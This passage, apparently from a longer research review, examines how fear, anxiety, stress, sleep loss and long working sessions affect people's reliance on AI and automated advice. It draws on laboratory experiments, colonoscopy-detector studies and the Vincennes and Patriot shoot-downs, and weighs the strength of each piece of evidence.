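People can also get better at telling right advice from wrong, at least when they have time. In Shaw and Nave's third study, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately after each answer whether it was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither pay nor feedback, and followed right advice 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%. On the scale above, their *d′* was 1.22, compared with 0.31. Because participants received the pay and feedback together, the study can't separate their effects.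 These participants also had no time limit, so the result doesn't show whether people with 30 seconds per puzzle could have done the same. (The three samples and an extra online group of 81 add up to 1,375 people, three more than the total that Shaw and Nave give.)

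## Fear, anxiety and stress

The accounts clerk may be frightened as well as hurried. She might be waiting for a hospital to ring with her son's test results. Her bank might have warned her that morning that fraudsters are targeting companies in her town. Or the invoice software might scare her, because she has read that such systems make bizarre mistakes.

Worry about her son is incidental anxiety, because its cause has nothing to do with the invoices. The bank's warning produces fear of the situation, which in other jobs could be an attack, a fire or a dying patient. Unease about the software is fear of the AI. (Fear of blame is different again, because it depends on who will judge her afterwards.)

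Only the worry about her son is plainly irrelevant to her work. If fraudsters really are targeting the town, more of the software's "pay" recommendations will be wrong and she ought to check more of them. If the software does make bizarre mistakes, her unease about it is useful. So when fear of the situation or of the AI changes how much someone relies on an output, the change may be good judgment. We can't tell without knowing how dangerous the situation is or how unreliable the AI is.

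### Why fear could push either way

Anxious people tend to doubt their own judgment, which gives them more reason to accept an answer from elsewhere, so incidental anxiety should increase reliance on AI outputs. But anxiety also makes people pessimistic about what will happen next, so they may expect the AI to be wrong too.

Fear of a situation narrows attention. A frightened person watches for the danger she expects and may miss or misread evidence against it. Whether she accepts an AI output would then depend on whether it confirms the danger. Suppose a security screener gets 50 alarms and 50 all-clears from an AI system, and when calm she accepts 40 of each. After a bomb threat she accepts 45 alarms and 35 all-clears. She has accepted 80 outputs on both days, so an experimenter who counted only acceptances would conclude that fear had no effect on her. (She may also be right to shift,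 since letting a bomb through costs far more than searching a harmless bag.)

People who fear an AI will presumably accept fewer of its outputs. Some may also check the outputs more carefully, which would help them tell correct ones from incorrect ones. But fear of a technology can begin as doubt about one's own ability to handle it, and people who doubt themselves this way may not feel able to overrule the AI.

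### Anxious people and human advisers

The most detailed experiments on anxiety and advice involve human advisers. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight of them, with 979 participants in all. A chapter of Brooks's doctoral thesis, *Worry at Work* (2013), gives the full methods and figures.

In the first experiment, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Some then watched a climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit*, and the others a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. Ninety percent of the anxious group asked, compared with 72% of the calm group. Anxious people who saw the estimates gave them an average weight of 0.55 on the scale from 0 to 1, and calm people gave them 0.39.

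Anxiety probably made these people more accurate. The advice was always within 5% of the person's true weight, which for anyone under 200 pounds is close enough to earn the dollar. Brooks notes that two equally well-informed people should count each other's estimates about as much as their own, a weight of about 0.5, and that people in almost every domain give advice too little weight. The anxious group came closer to 0.5 than the calm group.

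Anger had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, participants who watched a film clip of a man being treated unfairly took less advice than the calm group, while anxious participants again took more. Gino and colleagues attribute this to angry people feeling more certain than anxious people. An experiment that groups unpleasant emotions together as "negative mood" could therefore show no effect because the two cancel out.

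The fourth experiment tested whether anxious people take more advice because they doubt themselves or because worry uses up the attention they need to think the problem through. Participants estimated the money in jars of coins, wrote about either an anxious experience or an ordinary evening, and then typed the colours of words such as "RED" printed in yellow, a standard test of how well people process conflicting information. The anxious group did worse on the colour test and gave advice a weight of 0.61, against 0.36 for the calm group. Self-confidence predicted how much advice people took, but scores on the colour test did not. The experiment measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so some other effect of anxiety could have both lowered confidence and increased advice-taking.

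The last four experiments tested how well people tell good advice from bad. In one, 103 adults rated other people's estimates of the coins in a jar on a seven-point scale. Calm participants rated reasonable estimates at 5.44 and unreasonable ones at 3.86. Anxious participants rated the reasonable estimates about the same, at 5.56, but rated the unreasonable ones almost as highly, at 5.29.

Two more of these experiments told participants something about the adviser. They gave the advice the following weights:

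| What participants heard about the adviser | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Earns money if the participant is accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Earns money if the participant guesses too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

When people had a reason to doubt the adviser, those who were calm cut their reliance by more than half, while those who were anxious did not cut it at all. Anxiety produced a clearer version of the rushed clerk's problem in the hundred-invoices example, making people more ready to accept advice and less able to tell good advice from bad.

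The table overstates the harm, because participants received the same advice whatever they heard about the adviser. The adviser who stood to gain from high guesses gave estimates that were on average $2.30 too low. Anxious participants ignored a warning about a source but, in this case, lost nothing by doing so. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The reduction in the gap between good and bad advice was statistically significant in two of the four experiments and just missed the usual threshold in the others (*p* = .08 and *p* < .07).

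A more serious reason for caution is that Francesca Gino helped collect the data for five of the eight anxiety experiments, according to Brooks and Schweitzer. They say they do not know whether she did so for the other three, and neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure and ended her employment in May 2025 after allegations of data fraud, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. The case began with allegations about four other papers. Gino denies any misconduct and told Byrne (2025), in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, that Harvard had blocked her from defending herself publicly.

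The figures also contain at least one visible error. Brooks writes that anxious participants in the third experiment were less confident, but by the averages she reports, they were more confident (3.62 against 3.00). Somebody may have swapped the labels, but nobody can check without the data.

Brooks and Schweitzer reported related findings without Gino in four 2011 negotiation studies, which Brooks also includes in her thesis. Anxious people made lower first offers, answered counteroffers faster and left early. People who believed they were good negotiators avoided most of these effects, which supports the role of self-confidence. The studies also suggest another way anxiety could raise acceptance of AI recommendations. Anxious people may choose whatever ends an unpleasant situation soonest, and clicking "accept" is usually the quickest way to dismiss a recommendation.

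It is still plausible that anxiety makes people take more advice and judge it less well, but the claim needs a replication by someone with the raw data. Until then, it is better to treat the large effects in the table as a hypothesis.

### Does the effect carry over to machines?

Self-doubt should make people more receptive to advice whether it comes from a person or from software. If a clerk thinks she is probably wrong about an invoice, the software's answer looks better by comparison, just as a colleague's would. But Gino and colleagues also suggest that anxious people lean on others because they want company, which invoice software doesn't offer. An anxious person who finds the software hard to predict may also see it as another source of uncertainty.

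In 2011 the psychologist Stephanie Merritt showed people video clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then gave them an X-ray screening task with help from a fictitious automated system. Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout. Early in the task, only liking predicted how much people relied on it, but later trust did instead. The system's perceived accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

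Merritt found that a feeling from an unrelated film clip can influence people's attitude to a machine. We can't learn much about fear from this, because the effect she reports is one of happiness, and a lack of happiness is typical of fear, anger and boredom alike.

A later dissertation that Merritt supervised at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Shirase's *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), did include fear. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in people before they used an X-ray screening aid, then looked at their trust in the aid, their reliance on it and how well both held up after it made errors. Emotions had no significant relationship with trust or reliance, but people's general propensity to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at the start.

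This is the closest existing test of whether incidental fear changes reliance on a machine, and it found no effect. Shirase claims only to have induced "certain emotional states", though, and if fear was not one of them, the null result is little evidence about fear. Fear could also have made people accept more alarms and fewer all-clears, as in the example of the screener, without changing their overall reliance. Even so, a null result from the same university, on the same kind of task, is a good reason to doubt that incidental moods have much effect on how people use screening aids.

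*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving-simulator experiment that did not test fear. Forty-eight students wrote for 12 minutes to make them happy, angry or neutral, then drove with a small robot that told them about upcoming events. One robot was always right and another got a third of its information wrong. Emotion made no significant difference to cognitive trust, which is based on evidence of competence. Happy drivers felt more affective trust, a warmer kind, but only towards the reliable robot.

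Zieger and colleagues cite one possible reason for such mixed results. In 2005, Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer found that happiness, sadness and anger changed how far people trusted someone they hardly knew, but not how far they trusted someone familiar. If the same is true of trust in machines, the clerk's worry about her son might affect how she treats the invoice software in her first week of using it but have little effect after six months. Most laboratory experiments would then overstate the effect, because participants are using the system for the first time.

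### Stress and the decision to follow

Stress is broader than fear. It arises when a situation demands more than a person can comfortably handle, and it affects both body and mind. Researchers disagree about whether to expect stress to raise or lower people's reliance on AI. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, cite Satterfield and colleagues (2017) and Litaker and Mayhorn (2020) as evidence that stress lowers both trust in intelligent systems and reliance on them. But a student project from the same year, *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, starts from the hypothesis that stress makes people comply more, especially if they think of the system as AI rather than ordinary automation.

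In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to induce stress in which participants typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unsmiling judges. They also offered some participants money for doing well. Everyone then tried to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, that alternated every ten rounds.

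Stress affected people's reliance on the reliable partner, though less than the offer of money did. It had little or no effect on how they treated the unreliable one. McGuire and Bernkopf do not give the direction of the effect in their summary, so it is unclear whether stress made people better or worse at discriminating between the partners. They discriminated better if stress made them follow the reliable partner more, and worse if it made them follow that partner less, since they then treated the two more alike.

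People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, particularly when it came from the reliable partner, and they were slowest when they were both stressed and working for money. This suggests that stressed people with something at stake thought hard before overruling a partner that was usually right, rather than panicking.

Yang and colleagues asked 36 people to imagine themselves in a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and then make choices about life in quarantine, such as what supplies to stock. Participants chose an option, saw a recommendation from an AI adviser called NAO, and could accept or reject it. The high-stress group rated their trust in NAO at 3.69 out of 7, against 4.66 in the low-stress group, a large and statistically significant difference. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted its advice.

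The stressed group may even have followed NAO's recommendations more often. When people were choosing supplies for a group, those under high stress accepted 55.3% of the recommendations that differed from their own choice, and those under low stress accepted 30.3%. With 12 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 4 points lower to 54 points higher for the stressed group. Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore can't rule out even a very large effect of stress on behaviour. It does show again that trust can be a poor predictor of reliance, since the people who trusted NAO least were not the ones who ignored it.

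One participant in the high-stress group explained in an interview afterwards that NAO's advice hardly mattered when choosing their own supplies, but that they felt unsure of themselves when choosing for others and almost always followed it. Five others in that group of twelve said something similar, and nobody in the low-stress group did. This is close to the account in which anxiety works through self-doubt, although the evidence is a few people's descriptions of their own choices.

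The experimenters also measured activity at 19 points across the front of the brain, using light to track oxygen in the blood. In the stressed group, activity increased significantly at nine points when people decided alone, but at only four when they decided with NAO. In the low-stress group, the number rose from three points alone to seven with NAO. Yang and colleagues think this may reflect the stressed group's lower trust. It could just as well mean that stressed people relied on NAO and thought less themselves. Counting the points that pass a significance test is also a noisy way to compare brain activity in groups of twelve.

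None of the choices had a right answer, so the experiment could not show whether stressed people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Imagining an epidemic for three minutes is also a weak substitute for living through one, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers can also study fear of a situation by raising the stakes of a task. Pearson et al. (2016) describe an experiment by Lyons and Stokes (2012) in which people relied more on automation when the risk was higher, but question its method. High risk presented on a computer screen may also make people more careful without frightening them.

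### Fear of the machine itself

People who feel anxious about an automated car tend to trust it less. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people videos of real self-driving cars. Before watching, some heard about the dangers, including a claim that self-driving cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Others heard about the safety benefits, and a control group heard nothing about risk. Everyone then watched one drive without errors and one in which the car failed to get through a construction zone, received bad guidance from a remote support team and did not properly explain why it had stopped driving itself.

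The warnings made no significant difference to trust, but the car's mistakes did, and part of their effect seemed to come through emotion. People felt more anxious and hostile and less confident when the car made errors, and those feelings went with lower trust. But they rated their emotions and their trust after the same drive, so it is uncertain which caused which, and losing trust in the car might have made them anxious. They also watched the drive on a screen and had no steering wheel, so the experiment measured how much they said they trusted the car, not whether they would rely on it.

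If Avetisyan and colleagues are right, frightening people about AI in general may do little to change how they regard a system once they have seen it work. A clerk who has read about AI's bizarre mistakes will probably relax after the system processes a few hundred invoices correctly, even if it will make such mistakes later.

Avetisyan and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Johannes Kraus and colleagues, in which people who felt more anxious when they first encountered an automated driving system trusted it less. The anxious people also tended to have lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities. This seems to conflict with Gino and colleagues' finding that people who doubt themselves rely more on advice. Both could be right, because a person may distrust a machine and still follow it if she distrusts herself more, as some of Yang's participants seem to have done. But Kraus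 measured trust, and nobody has shown that self-doubting drivers leave the automation switched on.

Some anxiety about a machine may be useful. Zieger and colleagues cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car explained its actions to the driver. Drivers were least anxious and most trusting when the car explained only why it was acting. They drove most safely when it explained both why and how, but this also made them the most anxious. Choosing the explanation that made drivers least anxious would therefore have meant less safe driving.

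### Smoke, drones and a missing comparison

Two experiments put people in frightening or deadly scenarios and found them too willing to follow a machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. The robot visibly got lost on the way with half of them. While they were in the room, artificial smoke filled the corridor and a fire alarm went off. The robot then pointed towards an exit they had not used before. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

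Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulated drone mission to identify targets as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

Neither experiment can show that fear caused its result, because neither varied fear. Everyone in Robinette's main experiment encountered the smoke and the alarm, so we don't know how many would have followed the same robot to the same exit without an emergency, though perhaps nearly all would have. They may have assumed that an emergency robot had information they lacked, or that the experimenters would keep them safe. Holbrook and colleagues varied features such as how human the robot appeared, but every participant faced the same life-and-death scenario. The targets in that scenario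 were also hard to identify, and uncertainty alone makes people take more advice.

An experiment that isolated the effect of fear would have the same robot direct people with and without smoke, correctly for some and incorrectly for others. It would also need some outputs that report danger and some that report safety, because fear may affect how people judge each kind. Real terror is hard to produce ethically in a laboratory, so the best evidence about it comes from disasters.

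### Two shoot-downs

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and picked up its civilian identification signal, but crew members reported an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. The captain gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

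Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. He used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the process in which the crew expected an attack and fitted the evidence to it. They had some reason to expect one, because a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

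This fits the idea that threat makes people fixate on a danger they expect. It also shows that fear does not always make people defer to a machine, since the crew acted against correct information on their screens. The closest thing to a comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby but not fighting the gunboats. Its commander watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

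But the two ships differed in more than fear. Aegis showed altitude as a number, so a crew member had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The episode lasted about seven minutes from take-off to impact, and a calm but busy crew might also have misread the altitude readings.

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

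The Vincennes crew rejected correct data and the Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications. If fear simply raises or lowers reliance, it can explain only one of these cases, but if it makes people readier to believe in danger, it can explain both. However, these disasters are a biased sample, because investigators of a shoot-down will always find people who believed too readily in a threat, just as investigators of an attack like the one on the Stark will find people who believed in it too late.

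The Patriot inquiries also found good explanations that did not involve fear. The British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned in training to trust its software. A calm crew with the same training and the same time to decide might well have fired too.

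## Sleep loss and long working sessions

In one careful experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid more thoroughly than they did when rested, and almost none of them made a mistake by following it. Most people expect tired workers to rely more on AI, because tired people want to save effort and accepting an output is usually easier than checking it. Some evidence supports this expectation.

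"Tired" describes several conditions. Sleep loss builds up with hours awake, and only sleep cures it. The body clock has a low point in the early morning, when even people who have slept are less alert. Long stretches of demanding work cause active fatigue. Passive fatigue is the drowsiness that comes from watching a system that rarely requires intervention.

In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews describes a driving-simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues (2013) that compared active with passive fatigue. Some drivers dealt with gusts of wind while others sat in a car that drove itself. When a van pulled out in front of them at the end, those in the self-driving car were the slowest to brake and steer.

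Checking AI outputs can itself be tiring. Students quoted in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) described mental exhaustion from checking many outputs and from rereading answers that kept changing. These accounts of how checking felt don't show whether the exhausted students checked less.

Suppose the accounts clerk has been up all night with her son. She could save effort by paying whatever the invoice software recommends, or by ignoring the software if judging the invoice herself is easier than deciding whether to believe it. Or she could notice that she is tired and try harder. The psychologist Robert Hockey proposed in 1997 that people under strain often make this compensatory effort, protecting the task they consider most important and letting lesser tasks slip.

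### After twenty hours awake

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) asked 32 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits until a part failed, which set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid offered a diagnosis, which students could verify by opening the relevant gauges and graphs. For half the students, the aid would also carry out the whole repair once they confirmed.

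Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., and had got up at 8 a.m. the day before the night session. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The researchers had trained the students for four hours, tested them, and warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid made 36 correct diagnoses across the two sessions before giving a wrong one towards the end of the second. Half of the students encountered that error in the day session and half in the night session.

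| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students' discrimination seems to have improved. Sleepiness could have slowed them down, which would account for the extra three seconds at night, but it doesn't explain why they opened more of the gauges. They also didn't become suspicious of everything, since with the aid's help they ordered the right repair first time for more than 98% of faults, with no difference between day and night.

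Each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the most striking comparison is based on 32 decisions. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a *p* of about .04. The result is suggestive, but too weak to establish that sleepy people are seven times safer.

The students' care also had drawbacks. At night they took longer to click an icon confirming the communication link, a secondary task, and they got slower as the session went on. Their other secondary task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, did not suffer. They also rated the work as taking more effort. In the final block, which they did without the aid, students who had used the version that carried out repairs had much more trouble managing faults at night than by day.

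Reichenbach and her colleagues had expected sleep-deprived students to check less, because in earlier experiments by Hockey and others sleep-deprived operators gathered less information while monitoring a system. They suggest that the students checked more because sleepy people take fewer risks, and also because checking gave them something to do and helped them stay awake. If the second explanation is right, the effect may appear only where there is little other work, and not, for example, in a tired clerk with sixty invoices to process.

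### Five in the morning

Working at 5 a.m. after some sleep also seems to make people check more, though it didn't make them any better at catching an error. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, tested 49 people on the same life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The early group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before anything went wrong. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, they also took more steps to confirm it than they had for a correct one. The afternoon group took the same number of steps for both.

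Clegg and colleagues conclude that this more active engagement served the early group well, but it is hard to see how. When the aid gave correct advice, 89% of the repairs people ordered were right, compared with only 17% when its advice was wrong, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Although the early group had looked harder, they still usually ordered the wrong repair when the advice was wrong.

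Training may explain why extra checks helped in Reichenbach's experiment but not in Clegg's. Reichenbach's students had four hours of training and had to pass a test, while Clegg's participants had 30 to 40 minutes with a slide presentation and then a short practice. Opening a gauge doesn't help someone who can't tell what the reading means. Such a person has a low chance of catching an error (*d* in the rule for when a check is worthwhile), and being conscientious does little to raise it.

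Participants also did a second job that combined four tasks on one screen. Almost nothing got worse at 5 a.m., but people noticed a red warning light only 64% of the time, compared with 85% in the afternoon. This drop occurred only when the tracking task was at its most difficult. Watching for the light was boring, and people generally rated it the least important part of the job. Tired people would probably also miss more unobtrusive AI warnings in the corner of a busy screen, even if they examined a recommendation in the middle of the screen with great care.

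Clegg and colleagues did not keep people awake, which removed most of the usual harm from tiredness. They cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which sleep loss did about three times as much harm during the body's night as during its day. Someone at the end of a first night shift is usually both short of sleep and working during the body's night, as Reichenbach's students were.

### The limits of extra effort

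*The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review of earlier research, concluded that short-term sleep loss leaves people's performance on complex, rule-based tasks intact, apparently because they find such tasks interesting and try harder. But even with this effort, sleep-deprived people did worse when they had to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan, cope with distractions or communicate well.

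A wrong diagnosis after 36 right ones is unexpected, so on this account Reichenbach's students should have handled it badly at night. But the researchers had told them to expect errors, and they could verify each diagnosis by reading a fixed set of gauges, a routine they could follow even when very tired. Someone who reads a language model's summary of a long contract at 2 a.m. has no fixed set of checks to follow and has to think of what might be missing.

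The students were also paid volunteers who knew researchers were recording them, and they could go to bed at eight. People can make a special effort for one night under those conditions. A nurse on her fourth night shift has to make the same effort unobserved and repeat it the next night. None of these experiments tested people after weeks of short sleep, so compensatory effort may well be weaker at work than in the laboratory.

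In a two-hour experiment with simulated drones, people's effort seemed to decline and then recover near the end. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four drones in a session designed to be monotonous. In the harder of the two main tasks, students looked at an image of friendly and hostile tanks and had 20 seconds to decide whether to confirm the system's recommendation about a strike. Their accuracy declined for much of the second hour but recovered in the final 15 minutes. Wohleber et al. think that students saw the drones nearing the end of their routes and tried harder.

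### Switching the machine on, or ignoring it

Tired drivers seem to hand over control when they can. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) had people complete a dull 35-minute simulated drive and let some of them switch on full automation when they wanted. People who were fatigued before the drive were more likely to use it. Using it did not relieve their fatigue, and it increased their distress. For the last five minutes, the automation was unavailable and drivers had to respond to an emergency. Those who had had the option of automation were slower to start steering.

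This is the clearest evidence for the common expectation, but it has some limitations. Neubauer and colleagues did not make anyone tired before offering the automation, so the people who arrived fatigued may have differed in other ways. Matthews's slides on the same experiment also give the opposite finding, that more engaged drivers used automation more. This is probably a mistake, since Wohleber et al., a group that includes Matthews, cite the experiment for the original finding. Choosing to let a car drive is also different from accepting a wrong output, because the drivers never had to judge whether the automation was right.

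*Fatigue and automation-induced impairments in simulated driving performance* (Desmond, Hancock and Monette, 1998) found that drivers in a simulator recovered less well when automation failed than when something disturbed a drive they had controlled throughout. Tired people may judge an automated drive to be easy and put in too little effort to be ready for trouble. If so, the main danger of handing over control when tired comes when the person has to take it back.

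On the tank task, the drone operators confirmed fewer of the system's recommendations as the session went on, although Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to confirm more. Confirmations fell among students whose system was right 86.7% of the time, and fell more steeply among those whose system was right only 60% of the time. At first they accepted more recommendations than the system's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted too few.

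Accuracy and acceptance both fell, so operators must have been rejecting more of the good recommendations than before, and the change did not reflect better judgment. Wohleber et al. suggest that evaluating the system's advice had become one more task, which tired operators dropped even though the advice would have helped them with a difficult job.

Experience could also explain some of the decline, since a student whose system is wrong four times in ten has good reason to rely on it less after an hour. Tiredness is a less convincing explanation, because students who reported more fatigue at the end had relied on the system about as much as the others in the second hour. The decline is still evidence against the idea that long sessions always make people more likely to accept AI outputs.

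### Colonoscopies late in the day

Hospitals record when each colonoscopy takes place and whether the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Researchers can use these records to study how often doctors find adenomas, and how much AI helps them, over a working day. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 1,780 procedures in two randomized trials at a hospital in Wuhan. Some doctors had a detector that flags suspected polyps on the screen, some had a monitor that warns them when they withdraw the camera too fast or leave a blind spot, and some had both. The researchers compared procedures that finished early in each half-day with those that finished late.

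| Share of procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Polyp detector | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Speed and blind-spot monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

When doctors worked without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell by more than half from early to late procedures, and they found no adenomas in 54 procedures during the last hour of the afternoon. In the combined AI groups, the rate was 23.0% early and 22.1% late. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline.

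That seems right for the monitor but doubtful for the detector. Among doctors with only the detector, the share of procedures in which they found adenomas fell by 10.6 percentage points late in the half-day, slightly more than among doctors without any AI. The detector group's drop was not statistically significant (*p* = .08), but the group had only 268 patients. Late in the half-day, these doctors still found adenomas in far more procedures than unaided doctors did, so the detector was worth having even though it didn't clearly stop the decline.

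A detector can flag only what appears on camera. If a tired doctor moves the camera too quickly, the detector misses polyps too, even if the doctor rejects none of its outputs. The monitor addresses how the doctor handles the camera, which would explain why the groups that had it kept performing well.

Results from Montreal are harder to explain this way. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analyzed 1,700 procedures by their place in the doctor's schedule. Unaided doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three procedures of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With a polyp detector, the rate was 49.9% in the first three and 39.9% afterwards. The detector's advantage disappeared after the first three procedures, even though the doctors' unaided performance showed no sign of tiredness.

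Performance with a polyp detector fell by about ten points over the day in both cities, while unaided doctors' performance fell in only one. Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors had stopped responding to the detector's alerts. Poor camera work is a less likely cause in Montreal, because it should have lowered unaided performance there too.

Neither team measured how tired the doctors were or counted how many alerts they dismissed. The Wuhan trials also did not randomly assign patients to a time of day. Patients seen later were slightly younger and less likely to have come for routine screening, although Lu and colleagues adjusted for both. Doctors may also have hurried more as the list went on, in which case time pressure would explain part of the effect.

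The decline is not universal either. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a small study of two doctors, found somewhat higher detection with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, though the increases could have been due to chance. It also cites reports of better colonoscopies in the afternoon, perhaps because some doctors work better then or have just started their shift. Lu and colleagues cite other reports in which shorter shifts removed the decline, though managers can make that change more easily than individual doctors can.

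### Tiredness or habit

People who accept more AI outputs at the end of a long session may be tired, or they may have got used to accepting them. Researchers can test this by spreading the same work over many short sessions. If over-reliance still grows, that suggests habit, since tiredness should fade with rest between sessions.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether boredom and fatigue produced the over-reliance that researchers kept finding in experiments on AI advice, which often give people 20 to 50 cases in a row. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI prediction shown above the text. Some did all 50 in one sitting, while others received them on their phones in ten sets of five, at least an hour apart. In each arrangement, some people also saw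 which words had influenced the prediction. Exactly one prediction in every five was wrong.

In the single sitting, the share of people who agreed with the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first set to about 60% in the last, according to the researchers' fitted line. In the short sessions, it rose from about 58% to 71% with highlighted words and fell slightly, from about 56% to 51%, without them. People also sped up. By the end, they spent less than half as long on each biography in the single sitting and about half as long in the short sessions.

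An hour's rest should be more than enough to recover from reading five short biographies. If tiredness alone caused the rise, people in the short sessions should have started fresh each time, and the line should have stayed flat. In one of the two groups it rose, so something carried over from one session to the next. Habit is a good candidate, since people check less when nothing seems to go wrong, as Parasuraman and Manzey found with reliable machines. (A long run of permission requests could have the same effect.)

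The evidence for that argument is weaker than it sounds. The experiment split forty-seven people into four groups of about twelve, so one person's answer could move a group's result by eight points. The fitted line also has the same slope for three of the groups, so the rise in the short sessions with highlighting was not estimated separately from the rise in the long ones. Participants also complained that ten sessions were annoying, and annoyed people may rush, so Zhang and colleagues say the cause of the rise remains unclear. Two years later, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) described the same experiment more confidently, as showing that over-reliance grows even when people use AI briefly and over a longer period, but omitted the group in which over-reliance didn't grow.

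Reichenbach's daytime sessions give some further support for habit. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had been checking less as the session went on, and opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings when the error came. The nine who caught it had kept checking, and opened all of them. Nearly everyone kept checking in the night sessions. The daytime students were rested, so sleepiness can't explain why the seven checked less, although boredom might.

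A better test would give people a long break halfway through a single session. If they came back as careful as they were at the start, tiredness would be the more likely cause, and rest breaks would be a sensible remedy. If they were no more careful than just before the break, rest breaks would do little. It might then help more to let them catch occasional errors by the system, since people watch automation somewhat more closely after seeing it fail.

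These experiments also differed in whether participants could finish sooner by accepting outputs without checking them. Zhang's volunteers finished sooner if they stopped reading the biographies, whereas Reichenbach's students and the drone operators had to stay for the whole session regardless. A clerk who can leave when the queue is empty has the same incentive as Zhang's volunteers, and after a sleepless night she has an even stronger reason to want to go home.

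## Repeated alarms and approval requests

Even a well-rested clerk can stop reading her software's messages if she sees the same kind all day. Suppose her invoice software warns her when an invoice may be a duplicate and asks her permission before sending a payment. On Monday she reads every message. By Thursday she has seen several hundred, almost none of which involved a real problem, and she clicks whatever makes the message go away. As a result, she dismisses warnings that may be right and approves payments that may be wrong.

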